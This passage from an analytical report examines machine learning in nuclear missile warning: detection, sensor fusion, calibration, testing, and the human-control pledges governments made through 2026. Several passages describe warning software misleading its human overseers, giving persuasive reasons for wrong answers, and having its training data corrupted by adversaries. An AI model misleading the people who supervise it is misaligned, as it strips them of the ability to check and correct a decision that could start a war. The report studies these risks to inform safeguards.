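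Patriot and nuclear warning systems also operate in different surroundings. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because they expected it to operate only during a nuclear war. That logic worked badly at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft could resemble enemy missiles. A nuclear warning system has fewer airliners to confuse with missiles, but it must work through years of peace, when virtually everything it detects is harmless.

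Air-defense crews also have far more real events to learn from than nuclear warning crews, who have never seen a real attack. In about a month, Patriot units observed tens of thousands of flights and engaged real missiles. Exercises can make up for some of this lack of experience. After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended that live missile exercises include drones flying like airliners close to simulated enemy targets. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with surprises they hadn't been briefed on. Similar exercises with simulated sensor data could supply the missing human baseline for nuclear warning.

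## What AI could improve in missile warning, and what limits it

Nuclear warning crews have never seen a real nuclear attack, and software that learns from examples has never been trained on one. But the software can be trained on far more ordinary launches than any officer could study. American sensors detected and tracked more than 6,000 missile launches worldwide in 2025, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*, the commanding general's statement to the Senate (Whiting, 2026). Data from those launches could help software a lot in recognizing a missile, but much less in recognizing an attack on the United States.

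### What AI already does

The term AI can cover both rule-based software, in which programmers write the rules (for example, that a heat source above a certain brightness triggers an alert), and machine learning, in which software derives rules from examples. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes an unclassified workshop of 30 officials and specialists, who broadly agreed that AI was already part of nuclear command, mainly in early warning and signal processing. The report describes the American systems as rule-based. It says the military is probably exploring machine learning and leaves open whether it is considering language models. Much of the equipment is too old to run newer AI.

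Official statements mostly describe plans. STRATCOM said in 2024 that it was developing AI tools to support human decisions. In March 2025, its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate that AI would speed up human decision-making and help protect nuclear command networks from intruders. He also said a gap remained before nuclear systems could adopt machine learning. Researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that the cybersecurity work was continuing, but that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work.

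Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the United States is already integrating cutting-edge AI into nuclear command, though they acknowledge that they had to infer much of their account from open sources. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have let government nuclear laboratories test their language models. These tests show that the laboratories are interested, but not that a language model handles missile warnings.

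The evidence of work on missile tracking is firmer. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The most detailed public request is the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a solicitation that closes on 24 September 2026. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wants software that merges video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports into one picture of missile and space threats. The software should show results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably two, and attach a confidence score to each alert. It should be able to run with a human in the loop, with a human on the loop, or fully automatically.

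The solicitation doesn't mention nuclear warning, and it shows what the military wants rather than what any software can do. It sets numerical targets for speed and data volume, but for accuracy the military asks only for evidence of "significant" improvement over existing systems. Bidders who reach the second round will receive more details, which may include error rates.

AI could also enter nuclear warning indirectly, through missile defense. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that Northrop Grumman and BAE have each partnered with an AI company to add AI to missile defenses. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, wants to combine AI with new tracking satellites and interceptors in orbit. Missile warning and missile defense share sensors, so software built for one could end up serving the other. Cotton called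 for research into this kind of "indirect integration", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*.

Sharing software this way could cause the reverse of the problem that arose when Patriot used logic from a system designed for nuclear war. Missile defense software might have a low alarm threshold because a false alarm only wastes an interceptor, but that threshold could be far too low for a warning that reaches the president.

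None of these statements, requests and reports gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for machine learning in missile warning. The argument that it would improve warning is therefore based on how the software would work.

### How software could recognize a false alarm

A satellite can measure how bright a heat source is, how the brightness changes and how the source moves. These measurements can help distinguish sunlight on a cloud from a rocket, which accelerates along a path and loses its plume when the engine stops. The American system already compares plumes with recordings of earlier launches. Machine learning could combine more of these clues, including in ways no programmer thought of. Northrop Grumman's software, for instance, uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile.

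If this works, the scores of missiles and harmless objects will overlap less, an improvement that changing the threshold can't achieve. It might have prevented the Soviet false alarm of 1983, but only if the training data had included reflections like those that caused it. The Oko satellites were new, so engineers may have had few examples.

Better software might also count missiles more accurately. The Defense Innovation Unit writes that existing tools struggle to distinguish objects that are close together. Officers use the number of missiles to judge what an enemy might be doing, as Petrov did when he doubted that an attack would involve only five missiles.

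Combining sensors offers a different gain. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds, with each sensor's reading multiplying the odds of an attack:

odds after = odds before × R₁ × R₂

Here R is the probability of a sensor's reading if missiles are coming, divided by its probability if they aren't. The formula assumes the sensors' errors are independent.

A sensor that detects nothing also provides evidence. Suppose the probability of an attack is 50% after a satellite report, but a radar that would detect 99% of missiles on that path detects nothing. R for the radar is about 0.01, so the probability falls to about 1%. Officers reasoned this way informally during the 1979 false alarm, and software could do the calculation for every sensor within seconds.

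But if the radar was switched off or facing the wrong way, its failure to detect anything is not evidence either way. R is then 1, and the probability should stay at 50%. Software that ignored this would dismiss an attack that had a 50% chance of being real. The software therefore needs an accurate, current model of what each sensor can detect, which may be harder to build than the formula that combines their readings.

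Software could also look for faults in the warning system itself. Agahi suggests using AI to find unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to a malfunction. This has an advantage over using AI to recognize attacks, because the software can learn normal operation from years of ordinary data. It might have flagged the faulty chip that made the reported number of missiles fluctuate in June 1980, even though nobody had foreseen that fault.

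A fault detector might not be able to tell a broken sensor from a sabotaged one. An enemy might jam or destroy sensors before launching, and the detector could flag the resulting readings as unlike its training data without identifying the cause. A crew that treated every anomaly as a fault could then miss the start of an attack.

### Showing the crew why

An alert is more useful if the crew can see what it is based on. The Defense Innovation Unit wants each result to come with its reasoning, a confidence score and a record of where each piece of data came from. That record alone might have exposed the false alarm of 1979 almost immediately, if the display had shown that the missile data came from a test scenario and not from a satellite.

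Crews can check where a warning came from by looking at the sensor data themselves. An explanation in words is riskier, particularly from a language model, which can give fluent, persuasive reasons for a wrong answer and so could strengthen automation bias. A safer display would list which sensors have detected the reported missiles, which should have detected them but haven't, and which couldn't have.

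If software halved the average time needed to resolve an alarm, the share of apparent submarine attacks on the United States still unresolved at the deadline would fall from about 40% to about 16%, according to Barrett and colleagues' formula for unresolved alarms. The calculation assumes that crews would resolve the alarms correctly, which matters because a false alarm that software quickly confirms is worse than one that nobody has resolved.

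Workshop participants were also concerned that faster analysis might encourage leaders to decide sooner instead of using the extra time to check. The extra time would help only if procedures reserved it for checking.

### Forecasting preparations for a launch

The most ambitious idea is to detect preparations for an attack. Software could search satellite images and other intelligence for signs such as missile vehicles leaving their bases. Earlier warning would give leaders more time, and evidence that a country is not preparing an attack could help them reject a false alarm.

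The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives a rare performance figure for this use. It reports that a product from Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78%, were accurate. The product therefore made about 19 wrong predictions a day.

Readers can learn little about accuracy from the 78% figure without knowing what the company predicted. If preparations are rare, a system that always predicted "no preparations" could score higher than 78%. If the task was to predict which of fifty sites a missile unit would move to, 78% would be impressive. The New Republic doesn't report the test conditions, how the errors divided between false alarms and missed events, or how human analysts compared.

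Rhombus also claims to have helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases, which could have looked like nuclear preparations, was something else. Preventing such a misreading is the most useful thing this kind of software could do, but this is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot tell what the two governments would have done without the software.

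Forecasts can also create danger. The New Republic warns that they could encourage "left of launch" operations, which use sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes to disable missiles before they take off. When a satellite gives a false alarm, the error usually becomes clear within half an hour because no warheads arrive. But a country that attacks first because of a forecast cannot find out whether the launch would have happened, so it may never discover that the forecast was false.

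Surveillance that makes one country's warning more accurate could also make the country being watched more likely to launch in error. A state that thinks an enemy can find its missiles and submarines will doubt that they would survive an attack, and may therefore launch on weaker evidence. The New Republic quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, on the danger of using AI to find and continuously monitor other states' nuclear forces.

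### Thousands of launches but no attacks

Machine learning has no real nuclear attacks to train on, which is the most obvious objection to using it for missile warning. The best reply is that it can train on the 6,000 launches in 2025, an average of about 16 a day. Some of these were part of large attacks. Whiting told the Senate that Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in mass salvos during its twelve-day war with Israel, so software can now learn from real cases of many missiles in flight at once.

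Software could learn from these 6,000 launches to detect a missile, identify its type and predict where it is likely to land. It couldn't learn from them to judge whether the United States is under attack, because the correct answer was "no" every time. Software trained to answer that question directly could score perfectly by always answering "no".

Designers can avoid this by training software only on physical questions. If the software estimates that 200 missiles are heading for North Dakota, people can tell that this is an attack without a second program. Ambiguous cases are harder, such as a single missile whose possible landing area includes Alaska, or a research rocket launched near Russia during a war. Agahi notes that AI systems may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. Designers could give them news and intelligence reports, but the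 systems would have no past attacks from which to learn how much weight each piece of context deserves. People have no past attacks to learn from either, so they have to rely on general knowledge of politics and history.

Whiting's figure also counts only the launches that sensors detected, so it is not a detection rate. To measure missed launches, testers need an independent record, such as a schedule of America's own missile tests or reports from allied countries near a launch site.

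Developers usually make up for the lack of data from real attacks with simulations, and the Defense Innovation Unit favors bidders who can generate or use simulated data. Engineers can model how missiles fly and how their exhaust plumes look, then simulate thousands of attacks with different weapons, weather and broken sensors. Software trained on these simulations may learn patterns that would not appear in a real attack.

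AI warning software may also become more vulnerable to an error like the one in 1979, when test data leaked onto NORAD's screens. The more closely such data resembled the software's training scenarios, the higher the probability the software would assign to a real attack.

Engineers can check a simulation's physics by simulating ordinary launches that the sensors have recorded and seeing whether another program can distinguish the simulated data from the real data. If it can, the simulation is missing something. This doesn't test the assumptions about how an enemy would attack, which remain guesses by the people who wrote the scenarios.

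### Unfamiliar missiles and deliberate deception

Even a large training set covers only the past, so it may not represent new weapons. Whiting says China is developing hypersonic glide vehicles and a fractional orbital bombardment system, which would put a weapon into orbit for less than one full trip around the Earth. Such weapons can approach from any direction to avoid early-warning radars. China also showed a new ICBM, the DF-61, in September 2025, and North Korea has tested a missile that carries a glide vehicle.

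These weapons could defeat a rule that worked well in past false alarms, which was to treat a satellite warning as false if radar did not confirm it. Software trained on the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 might apply the same rule to a missile that had flown around the radars, dismissing a correct satellite detection and missing a real attack.

Testers can check for this weakness by leaving one missile type out of the training data, then seeing whether the software recognizes it. Developers can also design the software to report that an object is unlike anything in its training data instead of forcing it into a familiar category. Officers would then know that they had to identify the object without the software's help.

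Deception is harder to test for, because an enemy can study a system and adapt to it. The enemy could try to hide an attack, imitate something harmless, interfere with sensors or corrupt training data. Workshop participants thought the risk of corrupted training data was still high, and that too little was known about how and when AI models would fail. According to Whiting, China already has weapons that could disrupt or destroy satellites, and Russia is developing a nuclear weapon to use against them. In a war, warning software might therefore have to work with damaged sensors.

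A state planning a surprise attack wants the warning system to miss the attack, so its deception mainly increases the risk of missed attacks. The state has much less reason to cause a false alarm, which could provoke nuclear retaliation against it. However, another state or group might want to cause one by making it look as if two enemies were attacking each other.

The best defense against deception is to use several kinds of sensors, since an adversary would have to deceive all of them consistently. Merging their data into a single AI assessment could weaken this defense by giving an intruder one program to attack, which is another reason for crews to keep separate access to the original data. Human officers can be deceived too, and a program might detect small inconsistencies that they would miss, since fatigue doesn't affect it. Tests that use only tricks the testers already know can't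 establish how easily either officers or programs would be deceived.

### Confidence scores and the time to check them

A confidence score helps a crew only if it is well calibrated, meaning it matches how often the software is right. If software gives 1,000 objects a 90% probability of being missiles, about 900 should turn out to be missiles. If only 600 do, the software is overconfident, even if it correctly ranks objects from most to least likely to be missiles. Machine-learning systems can give high confidence scores to objects unlike any in their training data, which is when a crew most needs to know that the software may be wrong.

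Engineers can measure and correct calibration using ordinary launches, but they need many cases to check the high scores that matter for nuclear decisions. To show with 95% confidence that objects scored at 99.9% are missiles at least that often, testers would need about 3,000 objects with that score, all of them missiles. This may be feasible with 6,000 launches a year.

An estimate of the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States can't be tested against past attacks, because there have been none. That probability also depends on the base rate, which changes with the political situation. A single score for "attack" would therefore include a political guess that crews could mistake for a measurement. A good design would give crews a tested probability that an object is a missile and a tested estimate of where it will land, and leave people to judge the probability of war.

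Even a well-calibrated score causes trouble if nobody has time to check it. Participants in the workshop worried more about AI outputs that support a rapid decision than about outputs people can verify without time pressure, such as predictions of when equipment will need maintenance. Yet they placed early warning among the low-stakes uses, presumably because rule-based software already merges data there. That seems too optimistic, since the warning crew's report is the main information a president has about an attack in the first ten minutes.

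Agahi points to the war against Iran in 2026, in which the US military used AI to analyze intelligence and find targets much faster. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, and Agahi presents it as an example of what can happen when people don't verify the intelligence behind an AI assessment. The military's use of AI in the campaign doesn't by itself prove that AI caused this strike. The concern still applies to nuclear warning, because an officer can't check an assessment any faster just because software produced it in two seconds.

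One option is to do most of the checking of AI software before an emergency. People don't usually verify a calculator's results because long use has shown that it works. Crews could come to trust missile-tracking software in the same way after it had been tested on thousands of launches, but no comparable record exists for testing software that judges an enemy's intentions. Crews would have to check that software's reasoning in the few minutes available or do without the software.

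### Testing alongside the crews

The military could measure much of this without putting a real warning at risk. In a parallel test, software receives the same live data as the duty crew and records its assessment, but nobody on duty sees the result. Testers later establish what the object was and compare the software's answer and response time with the crew's.

Such a test would fairly quickly produce strong evidence of how well software detects launches. If the software missed none of 6,000 independently confirmed launches, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate below about 1 in 2,000. The true limit would be higher, because hundreds of similar missiles fired in one war are not independent tests.

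Ambiguous warnings are much rarer. Between 1977 and 1983, American crews held an average of about 143 conferences a year on possible threats. If they still held that many and the software made no errors in a year, testers could conclude only that its error rate was probably below 2%. The crews might also make no errors that year, so testers could not tell which was better.

The time that software and crews take is easier to compare. If software were a minute faster than the crew at correctly rejecting most of the 143 warnings, testers would know within a year. Saving that minute is probably the most useful improvement in assessment that a parallel test could demonstrate, because short decision times contribute so much to the risk in Barrett and colleagues' model.

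Parallel testing never includes a real attack, so testers would also have to feed simulated attacks to the software and to a separate crew in a training facility. It also hides the software's answers from officers, so it cannot show whether they would trust those answers too much or wrongly overrule them. Measuring this requires exercises in which only some crews have the software and the software is sometimes wrong.

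The Defense Innovation Unit wants software that engineers can keep retraining while it is in service, which would help it recognize new missiles. But retraining changes the software, so earlier test results no longer fully apply. Engineers could run every new version on all the recorded cases before using it, and keep some of those cases secret from the developers so that nobody could tune the software to pass. New versions would still need some time in a parallel test, and the military would have to decide whether to keep using the older, better-tested version in the meantime.

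### Where improvement is plausible

| Task | Is a gain plausible? | How to demonstrate it | What would remain unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizing a launch | Yes, especially for known missiles | Parallel tests on confirmed launches | Performance on new or disguised weapons |
| Combining sensor data | Yes, if the software knows what each sensor can detect | Recorded launches with some sensors removed | Performance when an enemy damages several sensors at once |
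| Finding faulty equipment | Yes | Faults deliberately introduced into a copy of the system | Whether it can tell sabotage from failure |
| Explaining a possible false alarm | Yes, for provenance and contradictions between sensors | Exercises with correct and incorrect alerts | Behavior in a real crisis |
| Forecasting preparations | Possibly | Forecasts recorded in advance, scored against what happened | Accuracy for nuclear attacks, and the enemy's reaction |
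| Judging whether an ambiguous launch is an attack | Uncertain | Mixed simulated cases given to software and crews | Accuracy in a real attack |

Finding faulty equipment looks like the best first use of AI in missile warning. It requires no examples of attacks, engineers can deliberately create realistic faults, and faults inside NORAD's equipment caused some of the most serious American false alarms. But this task may also need machine learning the least. After 1980, NORAD used ordinary software to compare outgoing messages with the data they were based on, and anyone can inspect the rule such software follows.

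The Federation recommends that the government compare any proposed use of AI with simpler changes, including changes in doctrine, that might achieve the same result at less risk. The workshop's participants knew of no agreed American method for such comparisons. A fair comparison would test machine learning against a well-designed set of ordinary checks as well as against the existing crews. It would also weigh the few minutes gained through faster software against the additional time a president would have if the United States did not plan to launch on warning.

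## What governments have promised about human control

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their promises differ mainly in how much of the warning chain they cover. A pledge that covers only the launch decision would still allow software to assess the warning a president acts on.

### From the 2022 pledge to American law

In July 2022, the United States, Britain and France made the first and broadest promise by any nuclear-armed state. In a joint document submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration made almost the same commitment that October in its Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear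 policy.

"Executing" covers the launch, and "informing" should cover the duty crew's assessment and the STRATCOM commander's briefing. But the three governments did not define which actions are critical or how much involvement is enough, so an officer who glances at a software assessment and forwards it would count as involved.

In February 2023, the United States included the same commitment in the first version of a political declaration on military AI, then dropped it from the version other countries endorsed that November. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* notes that nobody has rescinded the declaration, but without the commitment it adds little on nuclear weapons.

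Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a much narrower commitment when they met in Lima in November 2024. The White House statement, quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, affirms the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point. Scharre and Depp, in War on the Rocks, call this a valuable first step, and it did get China to address AI and nuclear weapons together after years of resisting nuclear talks. However, the commitment covers only authorization, so a president could order a launch because software had wrongly reported 200 missiles and still comply with it.

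A month later, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checking messages from commanders and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. The policy sets no penalty and no test that a system has to pass. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had proposed a stricter bill that would have denied federal money to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

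Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills in June 2026, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The bills are meant to preserve human judgement and accountability across the military, and to protect human skills as AI spreads. Protecting skills could matter for warning crews, who need practice at doubting alarms. Neither bill had passed by late November.

### Why nuclear-armed states did not support the UN resolution

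On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by Mexico on AI in nuclear command. Its central demand is that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until they have eliminated those weapons. The demand covers the whole chain, including warning. Like other Assembly resolutions of this kind, it is not legally binding.

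The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favor. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

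Three of the states that voted against the resolution had already promised human control in 2022, so opposing it does not imply support for automated launch. In its *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), the United States said its votes on nuclear weapons that year reflected its commitment to preventing nuclear war and a wish to make the UN more efficient. These general reasons do little to explain why it opposed this resolution.

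Britain and France seem to have objected to the nuclear resolution, not to the UN discussing military AI. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, and neither country opposed it or abstained. The United States and Russia voted against both resolutions. The breadth of the nuclear resolution may have been an obstacle. Command systems already contain a great deal of automatic processing, and governments could disagree about what "control" over all of it requires.

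Some supporters had the opposite worry, that asking for human control might make nuclear weapons seem acceptable. Zimbabwe (2025) said its vote in favor was not "a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons".

The clearest official text on early warning comes from countries without nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons warned about AI in early warning systems and in command and communications, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

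### The summits of 2026

The next NPT review conference was a chance to extend the 2022 pledge to Russia and China. It ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed commitment on AI.

The United States and China made more progress with each other. That same month, Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In September, they formally established it, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons.

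The channel could still be useful in a nuclear crisis. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that the governments must first agree on how serious an incident has to be before they report it. A government might also hesitate to admit that its nuclear warning system was malfunctioning, since a rival could exploit the information.

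Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure AI remains under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

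Bessent's version covers far more military activity than the 2024 understanding, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control". It is also one official's description of a conversation. Fakti's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that Bessent did not make clear whether the two sides agreed on any written mechanism.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a three-way declaration that promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI (full text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to HeadTopics' *Trump Xi Putin Issue Peace Declaration at APEC 2026 Summit* (2026). The rest of Russia's record consists of two votes against UN resolutions on military AI.

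India was more explicit in October 2026, when its representative Manish Tewari told a UN disarmament meeting that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) presents this as a sharp warning, but the principle of human control he stated goes no further than the one Biden and Xi affirmed. Pakistan's abstention in 2025 is weak evidence of its position.

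| Commitment | Authorizing or executing a launch | Warning and advice | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Both | Yes, where "critical to informing" a decision | Political pledge |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Authorizing | No | Political statement |
| US defense act, fiscal year 2025 | Executing | No | Statement of policy in US law |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Both | Yes, as part of nuclear command | Not binding |
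| India, October 2026 | Authorizing | No | National statement |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | "Major" operations, by Bessent's account | Unclear | No written mechanism announced |
| Parties to the ban treaty, December 2026 | Both | Yes, names early warning | Nuclear-armed states absent |

None of these commitments includes a way to verify it or specifies how accurate a machine, or the person supervising it, has to be. Verification would be hard. Outsiders can't tell whether Russia's Perimeter system still needs an officer's approval to launch, and it would be even harder to find out how much an officer relies on software.

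### The case against relying on a human in the loop

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies argue that these promises address the wrong risk. They say that stopping AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to prevent an unintended launch, because AI can mislead the people who remain in charge. It may report threats that don't exist, give no usable explanation of its conclusions, or work too fast for anyone to supervise. An intruder could corrupt it. Operators may trust it too much, or distrust it so completely that they hesitate when speed matters. Saltini and Pan conclude that promises of human control can create a false sense of security.

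The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, asks what meaningful control would consist of if leaders depend on assessments generated by AI. In March 2026, STRATCOM's commander said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, according to Daryl Kimball's speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The commander's statement is compatible with the promises governments made in 2024.

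A rule requiring human approval has some value, although the criticism is right about what the narrower pledges leave out. The rule prohibits machines from launching nuclear weapons by themselves, and in the small experiment with a misleading AI, people blocked most of its errors. Saltini and Pan's objection applies to the claim that the rule is sufficient.

### A limit on the risk of accidental launch

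They would add a numerical limit, modelled on the regulation of nuclear power. Early reactor rules required particular safety features without considering how likely each accident was. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American regulators made more use of probabilistic risk assessment, and by 1986 they had set a target that a reactor should have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a large release of radioactive material.

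The regulator illustrates this performance-based approach with skydiving. A rule can require a parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it. Saltini and Pan suggest that states similarly commit to keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below a limit such as one in ten million per year, using whatever mix of people and machines they choose.

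Engineers would check this with an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows each chance to catch it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warning software falsely reports missiles once a year. Automatic checks miss one in 1,000 of these errors, officers miss one in 100 of those that get through, and a leader launches in one in ten of the remaining cases. The yearly risk would be one in a million, ten times the proposed limit. If officers came to trust the software and missed three and a half times as many errors, the risk would rise by the same factor, but the system would still satisfy a pledge to keep a human in the loop.

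The actual probabilities are hard to establish. Observation alone is not enough, because by the 3/n rule a state would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show that it meets the limit. Leveson objects to calculating them because software and human errors do not behave like random component failures. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says that no current model can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis, and it favors a precautionary approach.

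Existing systems might also fail the test even without AI. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the yearly risk of a US–Russian war caused by false alarms is 0.9%, which is 90,000 times the suggested limit. Even the bottom of their 90% range is 2,000 times the limit. Either the present risk is far too high by this standard, or such models are too uncertain to show whether a state complies.

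Saltini and Pan accept that risk assessment handles human and organizational factors poorly, and they would keep layers of redundant safeguards alongside it. They think that even if states could not confidently calculate the risk, or found the lowest achievable risk unacceptable, the effort would at least show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

That is a good reason for a state to attempt the calculation, but a treaty limit would be much harder to defend. Saltini and Pan favor broad safety goals partly because prescriptive rules about AI are hard to verify, but a numerical limit would be hard to verify too. To check a claimed risk of one in ten million, a rival would need access to the software, the procedures and the failure records, and a government could choose assumptions that gave it a passing result. The limit also covers only erroneous launches, so it would need a matching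 standard for missed attacks, which no government would want to publish.

Standards for individual tasks look more practical. Testers could check whether missile-tracking software met a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, although these rates would not measure the risk of nuclear war.

### Fail-safe reviews and audits

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how its weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. In the Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier safety reviews: that a system would behave largely as designed, that human judgement was central and that engineers could test the technology adequately. She adds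 that most people who build advanced AI don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI, so a useful review would need both groups.

A country can start such a review without an agreement with its rivals or a single figure for the risk of war. It could also examine AI in intelligence and planning, which the 2024 understanding leaves out. But officials would probably keep the findings secret, so a review could make one country's system safer without reassuring anyone else. And software that engineers keep retraining could change substantially before the next review.

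To give other countries some assurance, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they limit the risks, with independent audits. Reports detailed enough to reveal much about safety might also show an enemy which software to attack or deceive. States could begin by disclosing how they test software, but not where in the warning chain they use it.

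Proposals of this kind were still under discussion at the end of 2026. In November, *Arms Control Today* published two features on AI in nuclear operations, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations* and *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026). The second calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The United States and China could negotiate some of these in their AI dialogue. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He was speaking about advanced AI in general and did not mention missile warning in the quoted remarks.

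## Must a machine only do better than people? The arguments for and against delegation

Governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons without saying what they would do if a machine judged warnings more accurately than people. It may seem obvious that they should then use the machine. That argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What matters is how many errors the warning chain makes.
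2. Testers know how often people get a particular task wrong.
3. A machine gets the same task wrong less often.
4. The state should therefore give the task to the machine.

Hardly anyone defends the whole argument for launch decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that very few scholars want to automate the use of nuclear weapons. The deterrence scholar Adam Lowther comes closest in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019). He complains that skeptics expect AI to be perfect before it replaces people, although people make mistakes because of stress, groupthink and bias. He thinks the United States has avoided nuclear mistakes through layers of safeguards rather than perfect individuals, and that AI would need similar layers. This is a fair objection to demanding perfection, but it doesn't show that a machine only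 has to do slightly better than people.

Others accept the argument for some tasks but not for the launch decision. Chris McGuire, a former American official who worked on nuclear policy, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI will greatly improve early warning and detection, but that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president.

### Why driverless cars are easier to judge

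The argument works fairly well for driverless cars. On American roads, a little more than one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence under the 3/n rule, that their rate was below one per 100 million. Ten thousand cars driving 100 miles a day would do this in ten months. Injuries and minor collisions are much more common than deaths, so they would provide useful evidence sooner. The comparison is fair as long as the cars and the human drivers are tested on similar roads in similar weather.

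Nuclear warning produces far fewer cases. At the average rate for 1977 to 1983, American crews would need about 21 years to assess 3,000 possible threats. Even if they made no mistakes, that record would show only that their error rate was probably below 1 in 1,000.

With cars, people can also learn from the first accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide until Boeing had changed the software. After an erroneous nuclear launch, the other side might retaliate before anyone could correct the fault.

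### Where the argument breaks down

The total number of errors is a poor measure because mistaken launches and missed attacks do different amounts of harm. Suppose officers and a machine each face the same 1,000 false alarms and 20 real attacks. The officers launch in error once and miss four attacks, while the machine launches in error three times and misses none. The machine makes fewer errors than the officers, three compared with five, but its errors start three nuclear wars and theirs start one.

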